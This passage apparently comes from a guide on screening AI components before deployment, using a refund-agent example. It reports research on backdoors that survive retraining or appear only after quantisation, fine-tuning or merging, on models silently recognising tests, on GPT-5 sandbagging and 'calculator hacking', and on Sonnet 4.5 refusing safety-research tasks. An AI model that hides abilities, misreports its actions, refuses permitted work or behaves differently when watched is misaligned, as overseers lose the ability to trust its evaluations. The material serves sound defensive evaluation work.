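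In a later replication on Meta's Llama models, further training removed the backdoor in some cases but not in others, depending on the model and how the researchers had planted it. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

Choudhary and colleagues got results that were just as inconsistent with image classifiers. They retrained the final layers with 20 passes over a few hundred clean images. The trigger still worked more than 99% of the time on photographs of everyday objects and animals in two of the three network designs, but its success rate on house numbers in ResNet-18 fell from 80.4% to 3.1%.

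An attacker can also deliberately make a model resist retraining. Training measures how much the model's error would change if each weight moved slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network with enough redundancy that moving any single weight slightly makes no difference. Every measured change is then zero, so this kind of training leaves the network unchanged. The rebuilt network gives the same outputs and is only modestly larger. A customer who tried to fine-tune it would probably notice that it wasn't learning, so this trick is better suited to models that nobody expects to change.

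### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Other defences leave the weights alone and change how the integrator uses the model. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing, which runs the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. If the trigger is a very small change to the input, the noise masks it. But the integrator has to guess how large the change might be, and too much noise makes the model useless. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), an attacker can defeat smoothing by planting a backdoor that also affects all nearby inputs, so that the noisy copies give the wrong answer too.

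Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this problem by using the structure of the task. The simplest illustration is a task whose correct answer *f*(*x*) is a linear function, with arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. For any *r*,

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

The integrator picks *r* at random, queries the model on *x* + *r* and on *r* instead of on *x*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query on its own is a random input, so a trigger in *x* never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on a fraction *ε* of all inputs, the result is wrong with probability at most 2*ε*, whatever *x* is. With *ε* = 1%, taking the majority answer from nine runs reduces the chance of error to below one in a million.

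The attacker could make this method fail only by making the model wrong on many ordinary inputs, which an accuracy test would reveal. The integrator doesn't need the weights or need to know what the backdoor does, so the method works even on a hosted model with an undetectable backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proves results of this kind for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain other functions with a simple mathematical structure.

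Refund decisions have no known structure of this kind. The company can't add a random message to a customer's complaint, run the model on the result, and then subtract the effect of the added message. The method shows that a backdoor can in principle be removed without being detected, but the company can't use it for now.

A less ambitious option is to check each input as it arrives, which the company could do with a probe. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation (2024)* takes this approach because it may be impossible to tell whether a model has a backdoor without seeing an input that triggers it.

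### How would anyone know that it had worked?

Suppose the refund company retrains its model and wants to confirm that any backdoor is gone. It can't test the trigger because it doesn't know what the trigger is. It can test the model on ordinary complaints, but a backdoored model would have passed that test before the retraining too, so passing it afterwards is almost no evidence that the backdoor is gone. Hubinger, Choudhary and their colleagues could measure what survived only because they had planted the backdoors themselves.

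A retrained network can regain most of its accuracy and still have a working backdoor. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained one of their networks, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after a single pass through the clean images, close to the original 80.2%, but the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

For backdoors covered by the theorems, no fast test can reliably confirm that a clean-up succeeded. Such a test would pass clean models and fail backdoored ones, so anyone could run it on a model before the clean-up and use it as a detector of the kind the theorems rule out. In those cases, the only good reason to trust a clean-up is a proof that the method works, like the one for linear functions.

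Without such a proof, the company could plant its own backdoor in a copy of the model, apply the same retraining, and check whether the trigger still worked. If it did, the company would know not to rely on the retraining. If the trigger stopped working, the company would have some evidence that the retraining removes backdoors planted in the same way, but the Llama results suggest that one planted differently might survive.

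## Does a model behave under test as it will in use?

A model with no backdoor can still do well in testing and badly in use. Its weights are the same in both settings, but the messages it receives and the tools it works with usually differ.

### Ordinary differences

The refund company's invented complaints are probably short, polite and complete. Real customers leave out the order number, change their story and sometimes take ten messages to explain the problem. The dummy account database always responds, while the live one is sometimes slow or down.

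Differences between test conversations and real ones can change the failure rate a lot, even if the model handles each kind of conversation as it did in the test. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of short conversations and 2% of long ones. If long conversations make up 1% of the test and 20% of real use, the company will measure a failure rate of about 0.12% in the test but see about 0.48% in use, four times as high.

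Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured such differences at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They then compared how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in these replies and in GPT-5.4's real conversations after release. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2.

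To find out why, the researchers repeated the exercise with conversations from GPT-5.4's own release. The age of the conversations mattered less than the software around the model. Without the software differences, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect they had run the model through a different set-up from the one that served users, and they have since corrected the problem. An integrator could make the same mistake by testing a model with one chat template or set of tool descriptions and deploying it with another.

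Use also changes over time, so a test that matches real use at first might not match it months later. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's release than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during that time.

### Recognising a test

A model may also respond to signs that someone is testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, without implying that the model is conscious. The term covers a model's ability to tell tests from real use, its tendency to consider unprompted whether it is being tested, and any resulting change in its behaviour. A model can have the ability without the other two.

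Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured the ability. They collected 746 transcripts of chats and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and showed them to 12 models acting as judges. Each judge answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the output was going to a user or to an evaluator. The researchers chose the questions separately for each judge, because questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another. The score for a transcript was

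*P*(eval) = (1/*K*) · Σ *v*(*k*),

where *K* is the number of questions and *v*(*k*) is 1 if the judge's answer to question *k* pointed to a test and 0 if it pointed to real use.

The judges' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where chance would be 0.5. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and 0.76 to 0.87 for Google. Model size may also explain some of the rise, since Anthropic's lowest scorer was from its small Haiku line and its highest was from the larger Opus line. The four open-weight models, the kind the refund company might download, scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

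Li and colleagues also examined 13 benchmarks individually. Three leading judges gave transcripts from these benchmarks an average score above 0.83, so the benchmarks are fairly easy to recognise. But the judges' answers depended on the question. GPT-5.4 usually said that a set of coding transcripts came from a benchmark but almost never said that their purpose was to measure a model.

The source of the real-use transcripts also affects the results. Li and colleagues had six models generate such transcripts and then judge one another's. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as most like real use. A study that took most of its real-use transcripts from Claude would therefore make the judges look better at spotting tests than one that took them from GPT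 models. The published AUROC range of 0.76 to 0.89 does not correct for this. Correcting for it raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 for the six judges with enough data.

The UK AI Security Institute made a more controlled comparison in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research if they worked as assistants at an AI company. Another language model simulated the staff and the results of the assistant's tool calls. To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers took logs of their colleagues' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had a model summarise the task in each session and then ran the same tasks in the simulation. Because the tasks matched, a model could tell real sessions from simulated ones only by the environment.

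The researchers showed three of the models pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise, often because the models noticed the unusually high stakes. However, all the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model had produced the simulated ones it judged, so the differences in style that Li and colleagues found could have affected the results for the other two models.

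The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models, but acknowledges that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught. Some behaviour carried over from the test to real work. Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the simulation, and also refused when one of the institute's researchers asked it to format text describing the test scenarios.

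The refund company can make its test realistic more easily than the institute can, because complaints about late parcels are low-stakes and a model is unlikely to identify them as a test. The company can use realistic names, addresses and order histories, and let the dummy database fail occasionally.

### Recognition that the model doesn't mention

An integrator that can read a model's reasoning can look for remarks such as "this might be a test". Souly and colleagues found such remarks in 36.3% of cases with reasoning switched on for Sonnet 4.5, and in 17.1% for a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

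A lower rate of unprompted mentions of being tested isn't necessarily reassuring. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's results for the next model, Opus 4.6. It mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, but when asked afterwards it identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5%.

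Open-weight models show a similar gap. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet for every model, at least 93.9% of the answers to test prompts contained no sign that the model had noticed. The internal signal also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test.

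Even an integrator with the weights may be unable to detect silent recognition reliably. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity using ten probes and two other kinds of tool, but none did so reliably. If a probe finds no sign of recognition, the refund company therefore shouldn't take that as evidence that its model treats a test as real.

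Outside evaluators have the same problem. METR (2026), which evaluates leading models, saw OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reasoning about its test environment. METR says it might worry more if later models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, because those models could have learned to evade detection. Ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Heidari and colleagues report that another evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

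### Does recognition change behaviour?

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, altered three open-weight models' recognition that they were being tested. They found the pattern of internal activity that accompanied the models' remarks about being tested, and edited the weights to strengthen or weaken it. They then gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript, each in two versions, naming either a real or an invented institution. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model carried out.

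| Model | Institution | Unedited | Awareness weakened | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 36.2 | 28.8 | 56.3 |
| QwQ | Invented | 69.7 | 53.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 | Real | 20.1 | 41.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 | Invented | 37.5 | 68.0 | 42.2 |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 12.0 | 9.4 | 27.5 |
| Distill-Qwen | Invented | 20.8 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

Two of the models did more harm when edited to be more likely to conclude that they were being tested, so a recognisable test would exaggerate their risk. Qwen3 did about twice as much harm when edited to be less likely to conclude this, so a recognisable test would make it look safer than it is. However, both edits increased the harm Qwen3 did, so part of the change may come from altering the weights at all. Harm did not change significantly on two other sets of harmful requests, perhaps because the researchers' grader missed partial compliance.

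The unedited models carried out the tasks nearly twice as often when the institution was invented as when it was real. This may have little to do with recognising a test, since forging a transcript from a university that doesn't exist hurts nobody. Still, if the refund company fills its tests with customers called "Test User", the failure rate it measures may differ from the rate with real names.

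Changing a few words in the prompt can also change how a model behaves. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests, each in its original form and with four different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. But only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a significant change.

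Nayan and colleagues also compared several measures of evaluation awareness across models and found that only one of 15 correlations was significant. It was strong (−0.79), with models that were better at recognising tests tending to be less resistant to changes in framing. A high score for recognising tests may therefore be a warning sign that a model's behaviour depends on how a request is framed. The other measures were only weakly related, so Nayan and colleagues conclude that no single awareness score reliably indicates how safely a model will behave in use.

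Evidence is scarcer for the strongest closed models because outsiders can't edit them. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for its Mythos Preview model, says that suppressing signals related to testing made the model more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with those signals suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without suppression.

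### Deliberate underperformance

A model could hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on tests of what it can do. Researchers call this sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid having abilities removed. A dishonest supplier could also train a model to sandbag.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise the UK AI Security Institute ran to see whether examiners could detect models that underperform on tests. One team prepared five versions of an open-weight model. Two performed below their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to work out which were which, using transcripts, different prompts and internal probes. It classified only one of the five correctly,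 missing one of the underperforming models and suspecting all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Training on a single correct worked example of the test task restored both sandbaggers to full performance. It also improved some of the harmless models, so it didn't show which models were sandbagging. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and a model that underperformed for reasons of its own might be harder to restore than one locked with a password.

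If the refund company's model does badly at refunds, the company can choose another, whatever the reason. Sandbagging matters more if the company wants to know whether the model could get around the limits on its refund tool. It could train a copy of the model on a few correct examples of getting around those limits and then test the copy, without having to decide whether the original was hiding anything. Training on examples of other tasks didn't work in the exercise, so the company would have to know which ability it was worried about.

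### Replaying real cases

The supplier of a hosted model may not show the model's reasoning, and even the institute didn't have access to GPT-5's. But an integrator usually has real cases from its own business, which most outside evaluators lack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and the setting that matters most to the refund company is its own helpdesk.

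The company could replay last year's complaints as Williams and colleagues did, cutting off each conversation after a customer's message and letting the model choose the next step. It could then compare the model's decisions with its staff's.

One advantage of replayed conversations is that they look real. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of replayed ones. That result may be a little optimistic for the refund company, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had originally taken part in, while the company's logs contain replies by its staff. Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages of a conversation and found that traces of the original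 writer still affected judges' scores.

Replay predicted the direction of changes fairly well. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half between OpenAI's models, its predictions were right 84% of the time. Where OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, predictions from replay were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions from those prompts. Compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, replay gave the better forecast for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. Replay is probably most useful when the new component is very different from the old one, such as when a model takes over from people.

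Tools make replay harder, since the model can't be allowed to issue last year's refunds again. Williams and colleagues had a second model play the part of the tools in coding sessions. When the second model had no extra information, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. The refund agent has only two tools, so a copy of the accounts from the original date and a stand-in refund function might be enough.

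A company with no past cases could start with public conversations. When Williams and colleagues tried this with conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But public conversations would include few refund disputes.

Replay can find only failures that past cases provoke. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Last year's customers also had no reason to try attacks designed for the new model. Because the customer can't answer the model's new reply, replaying single replies won't show whether someone could gradually push the agent into a failure over several messages.

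### Running alongside the existing system

In parallel running, the company's staff still decide every complaint. The model gets a copy of each one and produces its own decision, which nobody acts on. This tests the model on this week's customers, products and outages instead of last year's, and lets the company measure how quickly the model responds under a realistic load.

Staff don't have to review every decision. If the model's decisions differ from theirs on 2% of 10,000 complaints, they have 200 to read. They should also check a random sample of the matching decisions, because the model may make the same mistakes they do. As in the earlier tests, the logs should record every attempted tool call. The stand-in refund tool should return an ordinary confirmation, because the model would learn from a message such as "simulation only" that its actions had no effect.

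The main weakness is that customers respond to the staff, not to the model, so after the first reply the model is following a conversation that it might have taken in another direction. Attackers are also likely to be absent, because someone who knows a secret trigger gains nothing by using it while people still make the decisions.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the model makes real decisions for a small share of customers, and the company increases the share if the results are good. For the first time, customers answer the model's own replies and its refund decisions take effect. The company can limit the damage by capping the refunds the model may approve and keeping the old system ready to take over. It should choose the customers at random, because a trial on easy complaints provides little evidence of how the model handles difficult ones.

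A small stage can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose the agent will eventually handle a million calls a day and makes a serious mistake on one in 100,000. At full scale, that is ten mistakes a day. A stage with 1% of the traffic handles 10,000 calls a day, and the chance that it gets through two weeks without a single such mistake is

(1 − 0.00001)^140,000 ≈ 25%.

The company must also notice the mistakes that do occur. Customers wrongly denied a refund will complain, but most who wrongly receive one won't, so staff need to audit a random sample of approved refunds.

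An attacker can wait until the release is complete and the cap is gone, and a planted trigger could be a sign of full deployment, such as a later date. A supplier that hosts the model might also change it after the last stage. The company therefore has good reason to keep the cap and the random audits after moving every customer to the new system.

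## Is the component that was tested the one that runs?

A test result applies to the model as it was when tested. Before deployment, the refund company may compress the model, train it further or merge it with another one. If it uses a hosted model, the supplier can change what runs under the same name. Pinning a hash protects the company from other people's changes to its files, but not from the effects of its own.

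### What rounding does to the weights

Quantisation is the change the company is most likely to make. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes how the simplest methods work. The software splits the weights into small blocks and divides every weight in a block by the block's largest absolute value. It then rounds each result to the nearest value on a short fixed list, and saves the rounded values and the divisor. When the model runs, the software multiplies each rounded value by the divisor to approximate the original weight.

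Suppose the list has only five values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. (A real 4-bit format has up to 16.) Here are two blocks of four weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 0.80 | 0.31 | −0.22 | 0.05 |
| Block A divided by 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.39 | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| Block B | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| Block B divided by 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.69 | −0.56 | −0.19 |
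| Either block after rounding | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Either block as the model uses it | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |

Just as the different blocks become identical, a model that handles refunds properly and one that doesn't could both round to the same quantised model. If the quantised model behaves badly, testing the good full-precision version would not reveal the problem.

Rounding an ordinary model's weights usually changes its behaviour little, because the errors are small and nobody has deliberately shaped them. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared five models with their 8-bit copies. On a broad test of knowledge, no model's score changed by more than half a percentage point. Results on harder tasks were more mixed: Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on mathematics problems, while the larger Llama 3 70B rose from 29.6% to 33.2% on difficult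 science questions. A general benchmark can therefore miss a loss on the task that matters to the integrator.

### Models that misbehave only after rounding

Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit the rounding in quantisation. They altered several small models so that harmful behaviour appeared only in the quantised versions. One was StarCoder-3b, a model for writing code. On tests for four kinds of security flaw, the original produced secure code 70.5% of the time. At full precision, the altered version did so 82.6% of the time, so it would have looked safer than the original. After 8-bit quantisation, it produced secure code only 2.8% of the time.

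The refund company would probably use the GGUF format. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) made altered models that worked in nine GGUF formats at once. GGUF had seemed harder to exploit because its most popular methods search for the divisor that gives the smallest error in each block. The table gives some of the paper's results for Llama 3.1 8B, with a separate altered model for each column.

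| Version | Code without security flaws | Harmless requests refused | Answers that mention McDonald's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, full precision | 71.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Altered model, full precision | 100.0% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Altered model, 6-bit | 30.8% | 23.5% | 55.9% |
| Altered model, 4-bit (medium) | 36.1% | 23.4% | 77.1% |
| Altered model, 2-bit | 23.1% | 26.6% | 25.1% |

The 4-bit and 6-bit versions scored within one percentage point of the full-precision version on the general-knowledge benchmark, so the benchmark would not have revealed the change. The 2-bit versions lost about 13 points, which the researchers attribute largely to the heavy rounding.

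In this scenario the volunteer who makes the GGUF file can be honest, so the refund company would gain nothing by rebuilding the file or quantising the model itself.

In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to merging and to pruning, which removes some of a model's weights to save memory. They tested four models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters in 156 combinations of model, unwanted behaviour and transformation. In 137 of them, the unwanted behaviour appeared at least 20% of the time after the transformation. In the two models they report most fully, it appeared at most 6% of the time before any transformation.

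Small choices in how the user quantised the model made a large difference. Some quantisation methods use sample text to determine how to round the model's weights. With one such method at 4 bits, an altered Llama model inserted the unwanted content in 16% of answers with one collection of sample text, and in 82% to 95% with three others. With the first collection, a 3-bit version inserted it in 99% of answers and an 8-bit version in 3%. An integrator who tests one quantised version therefore can't assume that another will behave the same way.

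Zhan and colleagues also made backdoors that only worked after a transformation. At full precision, the trigger made the models answer in Chinese at most 3% of the time. After 4-bit GGUF quantisation, it did so 78% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 38% in Qwen3 4B. A scanner that looks for triggers would probably have to examine the quantised model, since the full-precision one hardly responds to the trigger.

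One possible defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before rounding them. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, this raised the share of secure code in the 8-bit version from 18.5% to 97.5%, with almost no effect on its benchmark scores. Ten times as much noise ruined the model's ability to code. The right amount also varied between models. A level that suited Qwen2.5 3B began to damage Llama 3.1 8B, which needed only a tenth as much. Since nobody has a reliable way to choose the level in advance, the company would have to test the noisy model anyway.

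Testing the quantised file directly is simpler, and Egashira and colleagues recommend it in a 2024 paper. This testing should catch a model that writes insecure code for everyone, but it would probably miss a backdoor, for the same reasons that tests miss backdoors in full-precision models.

### Fine-tuning and merging

Fine-tuning can activate hidden behaviour too. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, altered models of up to 3 billion parameters so that they misbehaved only after a user had fine-tuned them on harmless data. One version of Phi-2 mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning, 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and 47.2% after fine-tuning on coding examples. The rate was only 0.6% after fine-tuning on a dataset of general instructions, because its examples taught the model to answer normally.

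The effect also depended on how the user trained the model. In an altered Llama model, fine-tuning on medical questions activated the behaviour in 43.6% of answers at the usual learning rate (the size of each training step), but in 0.6% at twice that rate. Training an adapter instead of the whole model activated it in 8.8%. An attacker can't control these choices, but one who hopes to reach thousands of users needs only some of them to choose settings that activate the behaviour.

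The same study's results for unaltered models are more relevant to most integrators. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 4.4% of harmful requests. This rose to 24.2% after training on mathematics problems and 42.7% after training on coding examples, though neither dataset was meant to weaken its refusals. If the refund company fine-tunes a model on customer conversations, it should repeat its safety tests afterwards, even if it trusts the developer.

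Gloaguen and colleagues found that planted behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so a short trial run may be enough to expose it. They also suggest quantising the model or adding noise to it before fine-tuning, since either can reveal the behaviour with less compute.

Merging combines models without further training. If two models come from the same base model, the simplest method gives

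merged = base + *α* · (changes in A) + (1 − *α*) · (changes in B),

where the "changes" are the differences between each model's weights and the base model's. With *α* = 0.5, each model contributes half of its changes. Model A may refuse harmful requests reliably with all of its safety training in place, but that says little about how the merged model will behave with half of it. When Zhan and colleagues merged their altered models with safe public ones, compliance with harmful requests rose from about 5% to between 49% and 98%.

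### What can change behind a hosted model's name

With a hosted model, the company may not know that anything has changed. Suppliers often offer both an alias that always points to their latest version and a dated name for each version. A dated name is the better choice for a tested system, but the company can't verify that the name still refers to the same model, the way it could check a file against its hash.

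The component's name also leaves out much of what affects its answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, quantisation and new system prompts (the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message) among the changes a supplier can make. Different graphics chips, new software versions and requests sent to the wrong server can also alter the output.

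Anthropic had faults of this kind in August and early September 2025. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes a drop in the quality of Claude's responses to three separate infrastructure bugs. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms. Two customers who request the same version may therefore get it from different kinds of machine.

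Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the first reports hard to tell from normal variation in feedback and did not start investigating until late in the month. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. A dated model name would not have protected the refund company, because the faults were in the infrastructure. The faults were also intermittent, so a single round of tests could easily have missed them.

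### Comparing a hosted model with a reference

A company can check whether a hosted model has changed by comparing its answers with answers the company trusts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source.

The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the hosted model and to a reference, such as the developer's published weights running on the auditor's own machine. For each pair of answers to a prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

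*D* = *m*(reference, reference) + *m*(hosted, hosted) − 2 · *m*(reference, hosted),

where *m* is the average number of matches between two answers from the sources in brackets. If two answers match in 20 places on average wherever they come from, *D* is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If answers from different sources match in only 14 places, *D* is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12.

Chance will usually make *D* differ slightly from zero. To allow for this, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, recalculate *D*, and repeat this many times. If the original *D* is larger than 95% of the recalculated values, the auditor concludes that the sources differ. An honest provider would fail this test about 5% of the time.

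In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised and watermarked models. It usually detected a completely different model easily, but rarely detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted copies of Llama models from nine providers in the summer of 2024. They concluded that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Some copies were further from the original than a different model would have been. Each audit cost a dollar or less. The test doesn't show why a copy differs. A provider might have quantised the model, added a watermark or handled a sampling setting incorrectly.

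The refund company can't get reference weights for a closed model, but it can save a set of answers on the day it approves the model and compare later answers with them. This would reveal a change after approval, but not whether the supplier was serving the right model at approval.

### What these tests miss

Cai and colleagues tested several ways to detect when a provider secretly uses a cheaper model. Text classifiers trained to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself doesn't help much, because it may name its model family but can seldom state its size or precision, and a provider can instruct it to give a different name.

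The two-sample test also did poorly. For the smaller models, it detected a switch to 8-bit weights less than 20% of the time, so Gao and colleagues' figure of 77.4% may not hold under other conditions. For larger models, it worked better when the provider made the switch on every request. When the provider did so on only one request in five, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

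The formula shows why partial switching is so hard to detect. If a fraction *q* of the answers come from the cheaper model, *D* shrinks to *q*² times its full value, which is 4% when *q* is one in five. The auditor would then need roughly 25 times as many answers to see the difference as clearly, or 6,250 instead of 250. Detecting a fault that affects 1% of requests would take 10,000 times the original 250. If the fault is visible, such as garbled text, looking for it directly takes far fewer answers, since a few hundred will usually include a case.

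A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. The refund company can make this harder by testing with complaints like those its customers send and spreading them over normal working hours.

Log probabilities, which some APIs return with the text, provide a stronger test. They measure how likely the model was to produce each possible token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detected a change as small as one step of fine-tuning by requesting a single token of output at a time, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But the test works only if the provider supplies log probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service were among those that did not in March 2025.

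Providers could also use attested hardware to prove which model they run. In Cai and colleagues' trial with a small Llama model, this reduced tokens per second by less than 3% under heavy load. Attested hardware is probably the best protection against deliberate substitution, but only providers willing to be checked will offer it.

### Resellers and hosting companies

The risk is greater when the integrator buys access from a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examines "shadow APIs", which sell unofficial access to well-known models, often to people in countries the developers don't serve. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and studied three popular ones in detail. Of the 24 models offered, 11 failed a test of whether their answers matched the claimed model's typical style. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored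 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues say that a failed test is evidence of substitution but does not prove substitution or intent. A pass is also weak evidence, because a reseller can change models the next day. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished their paper.

Other researchers have since developed tests specifically for resellers. *KBF* (2026) compares the knowledge of the model behind a suspect service with that of the official one. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved the reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself, though with so few comparisons the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) covers resellers who substitute another model on only some requests, and estimates in advance how many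 queries an audit will need. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) measures false alarms only on services that run the right model with the reference settings, so an honest reseller that adds its own system prompt might fail more often than the published rate suggests.

Some developers check the companies that host their models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, investigated after users reported odd benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the problems to incorrect sampling settings and reports widespread differences between hosts and the official service. Moonshot now publishes a set of checks for hosts. One of them, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a host the official test conversations and compares the host's tool calls with those of Moonshot's own service.

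This check would suit the refund company well, because an agent that writes fluent replies but calls the refund tool incorrectly is useless. But the check was designed to find mistakes, and a host that wanted to cheat would know the questions.

### When to screen again

The company should run its final tests on the exact system it will deploy. That includes the quantised file, any adapter, the chat template, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the sampling settings and the software that runs the model. The company can record the hash or version of each and check them against the running system every time it starts.

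It also needs to decide in advance which changes require new tests, because the engineers who want to make a change will usually think it is harmless. These rules would be reasonable for the refund agent:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, further fine-tuning, a merge or a new adapter | The whole screen |
| Different precision, quantisation method or sample text for quantisation | File scan, behavioural tests and weight inspection on the new file |
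| New chat template, system prompt, tool description or sampling settings | Review of the changed lines, then behavioural tests |
| New software or hardware for running the same weights | Short test of refunds and tool calls, and comparison with saved answers |
| New version of a hosted model | All the tests that don't need the weights |
| Unexplained change in a hosted model's answers | Behavioural tests, with a lower refund cap until someone finds the cause |
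| Edited description or licence, with the same file hashes | No technical tests |

A template deserves more attention than its size suggests, as the GGUF models whose uploader armed them with a template edit showed.

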